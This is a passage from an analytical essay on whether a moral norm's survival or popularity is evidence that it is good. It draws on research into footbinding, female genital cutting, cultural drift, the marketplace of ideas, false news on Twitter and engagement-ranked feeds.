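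A Chinese anti-footbinding society founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, 99 per cent of girls had bound feet in 1889, 94 per cent in 1899 and none in 1919.

Not everyone credits the associations with the decline of footbinding. The anthropologist Hill Gates, whose findings Mackie discusses in a note, surveyed Chinese women and found that almost none remembered any campaign against the practice. Footbinding had been more common where girls did work they could do sitting down, such as spinning and weaving at home. Gates argues that it declined when cheap factory goods made that work unprofitable. Others have pointed to modernisation in general, as new jobs and schools drew women away from the patriarchal family.

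Mackie replies that modernisation came too late and too gradually to explain the end of footbinding. Parents still arranged more than half of urban marriages between 1900 and 1938, though footbinding had largely ended in the cities by 1912. He regards Gates's findings as compatible with his own, since families weighed a daughter's marriage prospects against the work she could do. That seems right, but it is a large concession, because the pledges may have mattered mainly in the cities and among the elite. The two accounts have similar implications for how far to trust old customs. Whether footbinding lasted because other families demanded it or because it suited household production, it did not last because it was good for the girls.

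### Female genital cutting

Mackie argued that the same trap keeps female genital cutting going in parts of Africa. The practice involves removing part or all of a girl's external genitals for non-medical reasons. In its most severe form, infibulation, the wound is closed to leave only a small opening. Mackie cites a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students in which 60 per cent of the women wanted the practice abolished, but 66 per cent planned to have it done to their daughters. The sample was small, but a harmful equilibrium would produce this pattern.

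Later evidence counts against a pure coordination account of female genital cutting. If families cut their daughters mainly to match their neighbours, nearly all families in a community should do it, or hardly any. Efferson and colleagues (2015), in *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm*, studied 45 communities in Gezira state, Sudan, and found that rates varied widely between these extremes, with families that cut living alongside families that don't.

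The footbinding model can produce such mixtures if families differ. Suppose 40 per cent of families value a bound daughter's prospects at 3 and the rest value them at 6 or more. Once the 40 per cent have stopped, a natural-footed daughter's prospects are worth 4, which is enough to keep those families from resuming but not enough to make the others stop. The practice then settles at 60 per cent of families. There, reformers can't count on a pledge by some families to lead all the others to stop. They may have to change what people want for their own daughters.

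Female genital cutting may help a family line to grow. *Fitness consequences of a socially learned behaviour* (Howard and Gibson, 2017) examines whether cutting raises evolutionary fitness, meaning a person's genetic contribution to later generations. Howard and Gibson used household surveys from Burkina Faso, Ivory Coast, Mali, Nigeria and Senegal to count the surviving children of women aged 40 and over. Cut women had more surviving children than uncut women in ethnic groups where cutting was common, and fewer in groups where it was rare. Howard and Gibson suggest that women who follow their group's norm find it easier to marry and have more resources for raising children. They stress that they are not claiming cutting benefits health.

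Macfarlane (2017), in *Claims female genital mutilation can have evolutionary benefits are unproven*, objects that these are only correlations, which differences in health care or disease might explain. The method normally needs data from at least 15 countries, but the study used five. The surveys also left out women who had died in childbirth, so the women whom cutting harmed most may be missing from the data. That is a serious omission in a country like Mali, which had 1,100 maternal deaths per 100,000 live births in 1990.

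These doubts are reasonable, and the finding needs better evidence. But if it is correct, it weakens the case for treating a norm's survival as a sign of moral truth. Selection would favour conformity to whatever the local norm was, so it would favour cutting where cutting is common and oppose it where it is rare.

In *Abandoning female genital mutilation/cutting (FGMC) is an emerging but costly parental investment*, Gibson, Gurmu and colleagues (2023) examined the first marriages of 358 women among the Arsi Oromo, a farming and herding people in Ethiopia. Cut women married younger and their parents spent less on dowry. Grooms' families paid no more for cut women, though they did pay more for women who had been to school. Parents who stop cutting therefore bear a cost, but it is modest compared with the one in Mackie's account, which assumes that uncut women lose any chance of marriage.

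### Power as a selector of norms

The pressure described so far comes from neighbours, with nobody in charge. Cofnas (2018), in *Power in Cultural Evolution and the Spread of Prosocial Norms*, argues that the standard models leave out power. They assume people choose whom to copy, but a ruler can impose a norm on a whole population by decree. When the models do include punishment, it is usually between people of equal strength.

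Henrich's main example is an experiment by Gürerk and colleagues (2006). In each of 30 rounds, players chose between a group whose members could punish each other and a group without punishment, then decided how much to pay into a common fund. Most began in the group without punishment. Contributions there collapsed, while contributions in the other group rose almost to the maximum, and nearly everyone moved to it. Henrich called this cultural group selection in action and observed that the players had not foreseen which group would do better.

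Cofnas replies that the design made foresight difficult, because the players could not talk. They could also leave a group whenever they liked, which hunter-gatherers seldom could, and everyone had the same power to punish. He points to experiments by Elinor Ostrom and colleagues in which players shared a resource that they could exhaust. Players who could confer before the first round quickly agreed on a plan and on penalties for breaking it, and achieved about 95 per cent of the possible yield after paying for the penalties. The two games were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people who confer briefly can sometimes find a good rule faster than people who choose separately.

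Cofnas holds that majority coalitions deliberately shaped early moral norms. His view is awkward for traditionalists because it implies that some of the oldest norms did not come from an uncoordinated process, and that anyone who trusts them is trusting the coalitions' judgment. That may be sensible if a coalition included nearly everyone, but it is less so if the coalition consisted of the adult men and the norm was about women.

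Rulers' power to end a norm is also limited. China's Manchu rulers tried to abolish footbinding in 1665, with intimidating penalties, and failed completely. A possible explanation follows from the numbers used earlier. If no family accepts natural feet, a natural-footed daughter's prospects are worth nothing, so a ban deters parents only if the expected penalty exceeds the full 6 they would gain by binding.

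### Evolutionary conservatism

Some writers, whom Buchanan and Powell call evoconservatives, argue that natural selection equipped people to cooperate within their own group and distrust everyone else. They conclude that attempts to extend equal concern to strangers will fail or require too much sacrifice. Buchanan and Powell reply with their theory that people become more inclusive when they feel safe. The abolition of slavery and the growth of human rights suggest that many people already have.

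A conservative could accept all this and still say that reformers see the benefits of a change long before its costs. The cook who simplified the manioc recipe would have thought she had improved it. This is a good reason for caution when nobody knows what a norm does and the change would be hard to reverse.

But existing norms have hidden costs too. Mackie reports that Sudanese women who had undergone infibulation told an interviewer they urinated normally, but when she asked how long it took, they said about 15 minutes. They had no one to compare themselves with, because every girl they knew had also been infibulated. Conservatives weigh the unknown costs of change against the known record of the existing norm, but in a case like this the record is mostly unknown too. It usually helps to try a change in a few families first, as the pledge associations did.

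### Cultural drift

In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson argues that today's norms are worrying for a different reason, which is that selection on cultures has nearly stopped. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures, and when one adopted norms that harmed it, war, famine or disease soon let its neighbours replace it. Since then, nation states and later a worldwide elite culture have absorbed most of them. Cultures now rarely die, and activists change norms quickly for reasons that have little to do with survival. In terms of the Price equation, selection has become weak and norms change a great deal in transmission. Hanson calls the result cultural drift and thinks falling birth rates are its clearest sign.

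He thinks only some parts of culture are drifting. In *I fear maladaptive culture*, he explains that someone who wants to catch more fish can copy whoever catches the most, because the results are visible and one person can try a new method alone. He sees trouble when a whole society has to adopt norms together, their results are hard to see, and they change quickly with little guidance from reason. *Abstraction Worsens Drift* adds that modern people prefer abstract values to specific rituals, and that abstractions are harder to copy accurately because each person infers something slightly different from the same examples.

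One reader of his blog objects that birth rates have fallen mainly for economic reasons, since they have fallen in places as different as Japan and the West. Another asks whether drift might be good, because Europeans in 1500 would have been horrified to learn that women would one day vote.

If Hanson is right about weak selection, recent norms have not been through the selection that old norms survived. That doesn't automatically make the old ones trustworthy, because a norm that helped peasants through famines may not help their descendants in cities.

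### Is adaptiveness the right standard?

Hanson assumes that it matters whether norms are adaptive. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* raises the question of from whose point of view drift is a problem. Hanson expects that fast-growing groups such as the Amish may come to dominate the world in a few centuries. That would be selection working as it should. But he says he would regret the loss of innovation and liberality, which are values of the culture that would disappear.

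Hanson answers that lineages with maladaptive norms die out, and anyone who hopes to achieve something through their descendants needs those descendants to exist. This is a good reason to care about survival as a means, but it doesn't make survival a measure of what is worth achieving.

In evolutionary theory, a behaviour is adaptive if an individual would do worse by acting differently in the same surroundings. Barrett and Armstrong (2023) note in *Climate change adaptation and the back of the invisible hand* that "adaptive" in this technical sense does not mean happy or flourishing. In a society with blood feuds, for example, a man who refuses to avenge his brother may put the rest of his family in danger, so taking revenge can be adaptive even if everyone would like the feuds to end.

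Population growth, the standard that *The Evolution of the Market* attributes to Hayek, has the same weakness. Binding a daughter's feet improved her chances of having children as long as other families demanded it, and the reformers who ended the practice look much like the activists Hanson blames for drift. By this standard, the end of footbinding might be a step in the wrong direction, so we can't use it to identify good norms.

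### When to distrust an old norm

A norm's long survival is weak evidence in its favor when the people it harms cannot leave, because harming them does not lose it any followers. Adults who join a strict monastery and stay for life provide some evidence that its rules suit them, because they could have gone home. But a six-year-old whose mother is binding her feet has no such choice, so her compliance is no evidence that the practice suits her.

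A norm's age is also weaker evidence for it when people punish dissent, because nobody can tell whether the norm survives through agreement or fear. Punishing a practice can likewise hide support for it. Among the Arsi Oromo, the share of married women who said they had undergone genital cutting fell from 90 per cent in 2010 to about 20 per cent in 2015. Gibson and colleagues think secrecy may explain much of this apparent decline, since cutting is a crime in Ethiopia and some women who had reported it in 2010 denied it five years later. *Indirect questioning method reveals hidden support for female genital cutting* found more support for the practice there than people would openly admit.

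A false factual basis is the easiest warning sign for outsiders to check, though it can be almost impossible for people who follow the norm to see. Mackie reports that the Bambara of Mali believe a man will die if he touches a clitoris during intercourse, and that some groups in Nigeria believe a baby will die if its head touches one at birth. He calls such beliefs traps, because anyone who holds them will think testing them is too dangerous. Where every woman is cut, a belief like this could last another thousand years without anyone having reason to doubt it, even though a visit to a village where uncut women have living husbands and children would disprove it.

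## Judging ideas that win in open debate

Beliefs like these can last because nobody nearby disputes them. In open debate somebody usually does, and many writers have concluded that a society can leave its ideas to compete. Sparrow and Goodin (2001), in *The competition of ideas*, describe this view, usually called the marketplace of ideas. It holds that competition lets good and true ideas triumph and drives out poor and false ones, so the state does harm if it censors some ideas or promotes others. If this is right, a moral belief that has won an open debate deserves more trust than one that merely survived as a custom.

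The phrase covers three different claims:

- In free debate, true beliefs eventually prevail over false ones.
- True beliefs do better in free debate than under censorship.
- Whatever prevails in free debate counts as true.

John Milton, John Stuart Mill and Oliver Wendell Holmes held different views, although writers often cite them together as the founders of the idea.

### Milton, Mill and Holmes

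The poet John Milton, in *Areopagitica* (1644), attacked an order of the English Parliament that required a licence for every printed book. He urged Parliament to let Truth and Falsehood grapple, and asked "who ever knew Truth put to the worse, in a free and open encounter?" His confidence was partly religious, since he thought only God was stronger than truth. But he would not have tolerated Catholicism or anything he considered impious, and he was content for the authorities to burn libellous books that did not name their printer.

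Milton also admitted that a new truth often looks less plausible than an old error, because custom has prejudiced the people who judge it. This is hard to reconcile with his question about free encounters. If truth starts at a disadvantage, it may take a very long time to prevail, and he did not say how long. Without a time limit, the claim that truth prevails is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can say that any surviving error has not lost yet.

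Mill rejected this optimism. In the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), he wrote that "the dictum that truth always triumphs over persecution, is one of those pleasant falsehoods". By his count, the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities put it down each time. He thought truth had one advantage, which is that people tend to rediscover it until it escapes persecution long enough to grow too strong to suppress.

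Suppose a moral truth reappears once a century, and each time has a one in ten chance of taking hold for good. It then has about a 65 per cent chance of taking hold within a thousand years. But an appealing error that reappears as often, with the same chance each time, is just as likely to take hold. Mill's argument therefore works only if people rediscover truths more often than errors, or hold on to them longer. This is plausible for natural facts, because the evidence remains for the next person who looks. It is also plausible for norms whose victims can object, but less so for norms about animals.

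In his main argument, Mill compares free discussion with censorship. People can correct their errors through discussion and experience, but only if others are allowed to point those errors out. Anyone who silences an opinion therefore assumes he cannot be wrong. The silenced opinion may be true. More often, Mill thought, it contains part of the truth that the prevailing opinion lacks. Even if the prevailing opinion is wholly true, people who never hear it contested will hold it as a prejudice and may forget what it means.

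Mill thought people may rely on an opinion if everyone has been free to attack it and nobody has refuted it. This doesn't imply that the most popular opinion is probably right. An opinion can spread to millions of people without meeting a competent critic, and Mill thought that on any matter that isn't self-evident, ninety-nine people in a hundred are incapable of judging.

The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Marketplace of ideas* credits Mill with originating the market view. The political philosopher Jill Gordon disputed that reading in *John Stuart Mill and the "Marketplace of Ideas"* (1997), and Mill's text supports her. He wrote that on the great practical questions, such as liberty versus discipline, the minority opinion deserves to be "encouraged and countenanced" because it represents neglected interests. In market terms, that encouragement would be a subsidy, since markets themselves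 give minority tastes no such help. An article on the libertarian site Mises Wire, drawing on Gordon, points out that goods succeed by appealing to many buyers or to rich ones.

Mill also thought social pressure could silence people as effectively as the law, because the threat of losing a livelihood can deter someone from stating an opinion as much as the threat of prison. A debate with no censor can therefore still fall short of what he required.

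Holmes, a justice of the US Supreme Court, introduced the comparison between open debate and a market. In 1919 the Court upheld the convictions of Jacob Abrams and others who had distributed leaflets against American military intervention in Russia. Holmes dissented. In a passage reproduced in the National Constitution Center's *Abrams v. United States*, he wrote that the best test of a thought's truth is its power "to get itself accepted in the competition of the market".

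Holmes may have meant only that acceptance is evidence of truth, in which case the best available test could still be a poor one. This reading fits the lines that follow in his *Dissenting Opinion*, where he called the Constitution an experiment and said that people must constantly bet on prophecies based on imperfect knowledge. But in a 1925 dissent he wrote that if the public was destined to accept the case for proletarian dictatorship, free speech meant letting that belief have its way. In *The Marketplace of Ideas* (1984), the legal scholar Stanley Ingber takes Holmes to have accepted whatever direction society's evolution took.

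If whatever idea wins counts as true, open debate can never reach a false conclusion. Abolitionists would have been wrong to call slavery unjust for as long as most participants in the debate accepted it. Even a constructivist should reject this view, because an idea can win acceptance without surviving any scrutiny.

### Market failures

The remaining claims are that truth prevails and that it does better without censorship. In *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas*, Goldman and Cox (1996) examined a strong version of these claims, that people will hold the most true beliefs if only market forces regulate speech. They concluded that economic theory does not support it. At best, a competitive market satisfies buyers' preferences, given what each buyer can spend. It will supply as much truth as people are willing to pay for, and some people would rather pay to have their existing beliefs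 confirmed.

Even buyers who want the truth may not recognise it. Someone who buys a kettle soon finds out whether it boils water, but Goldman and Cox note that someone who buys information may still be unable to tell whether it is true after receiving it. Moral claims are even harder to check, since the buyer may never see anything happen that would expose an error.

False beliefs also often do little harm to the person who holds them. The law blog post *Ideas of the Marketplace II* (2016) takes up this argument from the economist Bryan Caplan. Suppose a million people are voting on a policy that would leave each of them $1,000 worse off, and each vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result. If a voter wrongly supports the policy, his mistake costs him an expected tenth of a cent. If the belief comforts him or pleases his friends, he has no selfish reason to examine it. Yet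 his mistake costs the million voters together an expected $1,000.

Moral errors can harm the people who make them even less. A voter who thinks that the suffering of foreigners hardly matters may lose nothing even if his side wins, because all the harm falls on the foreigners. Some moral errors benefit the people who make them. A slaveholder who believed slavery was just could keep both his income and his self-respect.

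Speakers also have unequal means. Ingber argued that the market favours views that established interests already hold, partly because mass communication is expensive. He also thought governments shape the audience's tastes in advance. Children must attend school, where teachers who can reward and punish them present approved values as education. Dissenters may then speak freely, but the adults they address will not take them seriously. On his account, open debate mostly settles differences among elites. *The Worst Test of Truth*, an article in the Tulane Law Review, adds that judges have used the market metaphor to protect this inequality. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court relied on the metaphor to strike down restrictions on corporate political spending.

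Ingber went too far in concluding that truth is no more than "preconditioned choice". If that were so, bias in the marketplace of ideas could not lead people away from the truth, and he could object only to whose interests it served. Schooling also cannot fix people's views as firmly as he suggests, since opinion on slavery and on votes for women reversed among people who had grown up with the old views.

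### Censors share these faults

It doesn't follow that a government should step in. Milton wrote that a magistrate can be misinformed like anyone else, and more easily if a few people control the press. Goldman and Cox add that the state is not always disinterested and may not be good at finding the truth. An official who bans a true opinion usually loses no more from the mistake than a voter does, but he can impose the mistake on everyone.

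The economist Ronald Coase (1974) noticed that people who trust governments to regulate goods often assume the same governments are incompetent to regulate ideas. He thought one view of government should apply to the markets for both. His argument could support less regulation of goods or more regulation of speech, so it does not settle how much to regulate either, but it does rule out comparing a real market with an ideal censor.

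Ingber compared open debate with the way officials regulate speech in practice, and rejected most reforms. He cites the legal scholar Thomas Emerson, who found that officials tended to overestimate the need for restrictions, push them to extremes and use them for purposes the law never intended. Even rules meant to widen debate could narrow it. From the 1940s the US Federal Communications Commission required broadcasters to cover controversial public issues and present contrasting views. Organised groups then made so many demands for time to reply that some stations avoided controversial programmes.

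Censoring opinions that rulers find immoral will also suppress some that later generations see as reforms, because rulers usually share the morality of their time. Mill's best example is Marcus Aurelius, whom he considered the most enlightened man of his age, but who persecuted Christians out of a sincere sense of duty. Before the American Civil War, several Southern states made it a crime to circulate abolitionist writing.

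The case for free debate over censorship is good, and better for moral questions than for many factual ones, but it doesn't justify much confidence in any particular idea that wins. A belief that prevailed against critics who were free to speak deserves more trust than one that a censor protected. How much more depends on whether people listened to those critics and whether the audience had anything to gain by being right.

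Debate can also be regulated without censorship. Economic markets operate under laws against fraud, and courts require each side to face the other's evidence. Such rules might expose a slaveholder who lied about how his slaves lived, but they could not correct his opinion that their lives did not matter.

### False news

Social media show which ideas spread when almost anyone can publish. In *Democracy is not a truth machine*, Wells argues that the web is excellent at bringing unorthodox ideas forward but worse at assessing them, because users promote the opinions they find most agreeable.

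*The spread of true and false news online* (2018), by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral, is the best-known test of whether truth spreads better than falsehood. They studied about 126,000 cascades on Twitter from 2006 to 2017, where a cascade is one tweet and all the retweets that descend from it. About 3 million people tweeted these stories more than 4.5 million times. The researchers classified the stories as true or false using the verdicts of six fact-checking organisations, which agreed at least 95 per cent of the time.

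False stories were 70 per cent more likely to be retweeted than true ones. True stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people and rarely reached more than 1,000, while the top 1 per cent of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000. The gap was widest for political news. Automated accounts did not explain the gap, which remained when they were excluded. Ranking algorithms probably explain little of the data from before 2016, when Twitter still showed tweets mostly in chronological order.

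Novelty and emotion seem to have made the false stories attractive. Vosoughi and colleagues found that false stories were more novel and drew replies that expressed more surprise and disgust. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors* reports that false rumours on Twitter contained a higher proportion of words for disgust, fear and surprise. Cascades of false rumours lasted about 150 hours on average, against 72 for true ones.

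False stories also seemed to spread through longer chains of retweets than true ones. Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, suspected that this was a side effect of size, because large cascades tend to have long chains whatever they are about. When they compared true and false cascades of equal size, the differences in shape almost disappeared. The same method still found differences between cascades of videos, images, news and petitions, so it could detect them. Juul and Ugander concluded that true and false news probably spread in much the same way, and that false news is mainly more infectious.

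In a simple model, each person who shares a story leads R other people to share it, on average. If R is less than 1, the average cascade contains 1/(1 − R) people. Raising R by 10 per cent, from 0.80 to 0.88, therefore increases the average cascade from 5 people to more than 8, or by about 67 per cent. False stories can thus spread much further than true ones even if people are only slightly more inclined to share them.

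The finding about size is also firmer because researchers can count retweets without reconstructing how a post spread. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) points out that platforms like Twitter attribute every retweet to the original poster and hide who passed it to whom. Researchers have to reconstruct those chains from assumptions, and the room for error grows with the size of the cascade.

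False stories can be rare even when each one spreads well. *Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks*, a study of the 2017 French presidential election, found only 4,888 shares of links to fake news among 60 million tweets, or about one in 12,000. The newspaper *Le Monde* compiled the list of fake stories and may have missed many. Each fake story was shared 27.3 times on average, while each article debunking one was shared 7.1 times, although the corrections were available to anyone who looked for them.

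The data of Vosoughi and colleagues are also subject to a selection effect. Fact-checkers investigate stories that somebody doubts, so the data mostly leave out truths that nobody disputes. The finding is therefore about contested claims, but those are the claims that matter for the marketplace of ideas.

Such results count against Milton, at least over days and weeks. Some critics think they also refute Mill. Heterodox Academy, which promotes open debate in universities, quotes the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who wrote that Mill's idea of a marketplace that elevates truth is "flatly belied by the virality of fake news". But Mill never expected truth to spread faster than falsehood. He admitted that free discussion often makes partisans more sectarian, and thought the benefit went to calmer bystanders who heard both sides. To test this, researchers would need to know what those bystanders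 came to believe, and what they would have believed under censorship.

### Moral words and outrage

Fact-checkers cannot rate moral opinions, but researchers can study the language people use to express them. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) examined hundreds of thousands of tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, using word lists to count words that are both moral and emotional, such as "shame". *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* reports that each additional word of this kind was associated with about 20 per cent more retweets, a pattern Brady and colleagues called moral contagion.

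In 2021 Jason Burton, Nicole Cruz and Ulrike Hahn challenged the finding with a deliberately absurd test. Bownds (2022), in *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks*, quotes their account of "XYZ contagion", which tested whether tweets spread further if they contain more of the letters X, Y and Z. They did in four of six collections of tweets, though nobody thinks those letters make people retweet a message. In a very large and messy dataset, almost any feature of a text may be associated with sharing, perhaps because it goes along with something else, such as length. The challenge shows that a statistically significant correlation was weak evidence that moral words affect sharing, but it does not show that they have no effect.

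Brady and colleagues responded with *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (2025). They repeated the original analysis on about 850,000 new messages in a preregistered study and found that sharing increased by 15 per cent per word. They then pooled 27 studies from five laboratories, covering 4.8 million messages, and estimated an increase of about 13 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 6 to 20 per cent. If the effect compounds with each word, a message with three such words gets about 44 per cent more shares than one with none.

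The larger study addresses the worry that the first result was a fluke, but it does less to show causation because it is still correlational. Experiments provide better evidence of causation. In theirs, Brady and Van Bavel (2025) found that moral-emotional wording itself affected what people said they would share.

The pattern is not universal. *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science on Social Media* examined tweets that mentioned COVID-19 research articles. Each additional positive word was associated with 7.5 per cent more retweets, while negative words made no clear difference. What spreads appears to depend on the speaker and the topic.

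Outrage and falsehood also occur together. In *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (2024), Killian McLoughlin and colleagues analysed more than a million Facebook links and about 44,500 tweets, and ran two experiments with 1,475 participants. Unreliable news sources provoked more outrage than trustworthy ones. Outrage increased the sharing of misinformation at least as much as the sharing of trustworthy news, and people were more willing to share misinformation without reading it first if it provoked outrage. The market-failure critique would lead us to expect this, since someone who shares an article to express anger may not much care whether it is accurate.

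Outrage can help spread a correct moral belief, as it did for the abolitionists. But their opponents could be outraged too, and counting moral-emotional words does not distinguish the two sides. In terms of the Price equation, moral-emotional wording increases how often a message is copied, whatever the worth of the norm it defends. The norms most likely to lose are the ones that are hard to get angry about, such as a duty to prevent slow or statistical harms with no obvious culprit.

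### From sharing to moral belief

People share things for many reasons besides believing them. Rathje and Van Bavel, in *The psychology of virality*, note that widely shared content is often not widely liked, so even the people who spread it may not approve of it. Reputation is one motive. In experiments by Brady and Van Bavel, people who shared moral-emotional messages seemed more loyal to their own political side but, to the other side, less open-minded and less worth talking to.

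*Moralized language predicts hate speech on social media* looked at tweets by politicians, journalists and activists, and found that those with more moral and moral-emotional words drew more hate speech in reply. The results were reported to be robust when the model was compared with one based on the letters X, Y and Z. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that debate will correct what sharing gets wrong. Abusive replies can be a form of criticism, but they are unlikely to supply the missing part of the truth that Mill hoped critics would provide.

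All the studies of false news measure factual accuracy. Nobody has a comparable collection of moral claims that independent judges have sorted into true and false, so nobody knows whether bad moral views spread more than good ones, let alone by 70 per cent. The findings bear on moral views mainly through the factual claims those views rest on. If someone condemns a group because of a story about what its members did, the way false stories spread is a reason to check the story before trusting the condemnation.

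A count of shares also doesn't measure whether anyone's morality changed for long. Repeated exposure can even work against a message. *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation when news of transgressions goes viral* (Brady and Effron, 2025) reports one experiment and two supplementary ones in which people condemned a wrongdoing less after reading about it repeatedly, apparently because their feelings had dulled. When the researchers also showed participants that each wrong had drawn over a million negative reactions, repetition still dulled their feelings but no longer reduced condemnation. *The Behavioral Impact of Moral Appeals* (2026), a meta-analysis, describes the evidence that such appeals change behaviour as mixed.

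The time scales differ too. Vosoughi and colleagues' data cover eleven years, and most of the cascades ended within days. Mill was writing about opinions that people suppressed and rediscovered over centuries, so an opinion that failed to spread in a 2012 tweet may still be rediscovered later.

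## Judging ideas promoted by engagement ranking

Large social media platforms now rely mainly on engagement ranking, which orders posts by their predicted clicks, replies, shares or viewing time. A moral view appears in someone's feed partly because people reacted to similar posts. How much those reactions count in the view's favour depends on what makes people react.

### How a feed chooses posts

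A typical feed works in five steps:

1. A program gathers candidate posts, both from accounts the user follows and from accounts she doesn't.
2. A model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely she is to react to each post in various ways.
3. The program multiplies each prediction by a weight that the company has set, and adds up the results to give the post a score.
4. The posts with the highest scores go to the top.
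5. The program records what she does, and engineers use the records to retrain the model.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) report in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that in April 2023 Twitter's model predicted ten kinds of reaction, including retweeting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. The weight given to each reaction can change which post ranks higher. Suppose a like counts for 1 and a reply for 10. A post with a 5 per cent chance of a like and a 2 per cent chance of a reply then scores 0.25. A post with a 15 per cent chance of a like and a 0.5 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.20, so it ranks lower even though it is three times as likely to be liked.

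Engagement ranking is a selection process that can complete a round in minutes, while a custom may take a generation. It is only partly uncoordinated. Nobody at the company decides which moral views will spread, but the company chooses the selection criterion and can change it, which nobody could do for a custom like footbinding.

Suppose 12 per cent of the people who see post A react to it, and 30 per cent would endorse it on reflection. For post B, 6 per cent react, but 80 per cent would endorse it. Both start with the same exposure, and each round's exposure is proportional to the reactions in the previous round. The ratio of A's exposure to B's doubles every round, so after five rounds people see A 32 times as often as B. The average endorsement rate, weighted by exposure, has fallen from 55 per cent to about 32. The average reaction rate has risen from 9 per cent to almost 12, so the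 feed would appear to be improving by the company's own figures. If exposure had been proportional to endorsements instead, people would have seen B about 135 times as often as A.

Compounding is less regular in real feeds, because people tire of a post and the program shows it mainly to those likely to react. The example also depends on a gap between reactions and endorsement, which may not exist for most posts.

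### What engagement ranking amplifies

Milli and colleagues tested this on 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in random order. Unlike most studies that count retweets of moral words, this comparison takes into account whom people choose to follow.

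The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely ratings vary. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24 SD. After reading them, people felt 0.17 SD worse about that side.

Overall, users wanted to see the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones (by 0.06 SD), but they wanted to see the ranked political tweets less than the chronological political ones (by 0.18 SD). So the ranking favoured political posts somewhat like post A, though by a much smaller margin than in the invented example. The comparison may also understate the effect, since people may have learned to write angry tweets because those did well, and the chronological timelines would then have contained them too.

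It is less clear that hostility itself attracts engagement. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) found that political posts on X (formerly Twitter) got more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Ranking by engagement could therefore spread hostility partly because it promotes political posts in general, including hostile ones.

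### Effects on people's views

Piccardi and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether seeing hostile posts changes how people feel. In an experiment in the summer of 2024, published in *Science* the following year, 1,256 American users of X installed an extension that reordered their feeds as they browsed. A language model checked political posts for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for partisan violence, and flagged any post with at least four. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it either moved flagged posts far down the feed or added more of them, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

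People who saw fewer flagged posts became 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more became 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers compare each change to about three years of the recent rise in partisan hostility in the United States. The estimates are imprecise, and the true warming could be anywhere from near zero to 4 degrees.

Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no such effect. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), a study conducted with Meta, which owns both platforms, covered about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users during the 2020 US election (Princeton SPIA, 2023). The researchers gave some of them chronological feeds for three months. On Facebook, this raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds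 and cut uncivil content by almost half (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*). But neither polarisation nor political knowledge changed measurably. In a companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 23,377 Facebook users saw about a third less content from politically like-minded sources, again with no measurable effect on their attitudes.

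Part of the difference may be that a chronological feed removes all of the ranking's effects, including any that limit the reach of unreliable sources, while Piccardi and colleagues removed only the posts they expected to cause harm.

The comparison group in the Meta study, whose ranked feed looked more trustworthy than the chronological one, was also not seeing Facebook's normal feed. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the feed during the experiment to limit false claims of voter fraud. They estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 per cent in that period.

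### What short trials can miss

An experiment on individuals changes only their own feeds. Participants with chronological feeds still saw posts that their friends had found through ranked feeds. Politicians and journalists had no reason to write differently, though they might if a whole platform changed how it orders posts.

Small effects can also build up over years. In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, the economist Tom Cunningham, who used to work at Facebook and Twitter, notes that the Meta experiments changed hostility between parties by less than 0.03 SD, while that hostility has grown by 1.1 SD in forty years. He guesses that the total effect of social media is 10 or 20 times what such experiments would measure. Even so, he doubts that social media is the main cause, because polarisation had been growing for 20 years before social media existed and other countries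 have not seen a similar rise.

Another possibility is that a ranked feed changes people's views when they first use it, and that turning it off later doesn't change them back. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested switching in both directions in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). In 2023 they paid 4,965 American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked or the chronological feed, which was assigned at random. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one moved 0.12 SD in a conservative direction on policy and current events. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. People who switched the other way showed no comparable change. Neither switch affected hostility between parties.

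The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed. This could explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect, since their participants were already used to ranked feeds. But only 24 per cent of the X users had started on the chronological feed. They had to choose that setting, so they may respond differently from other users.

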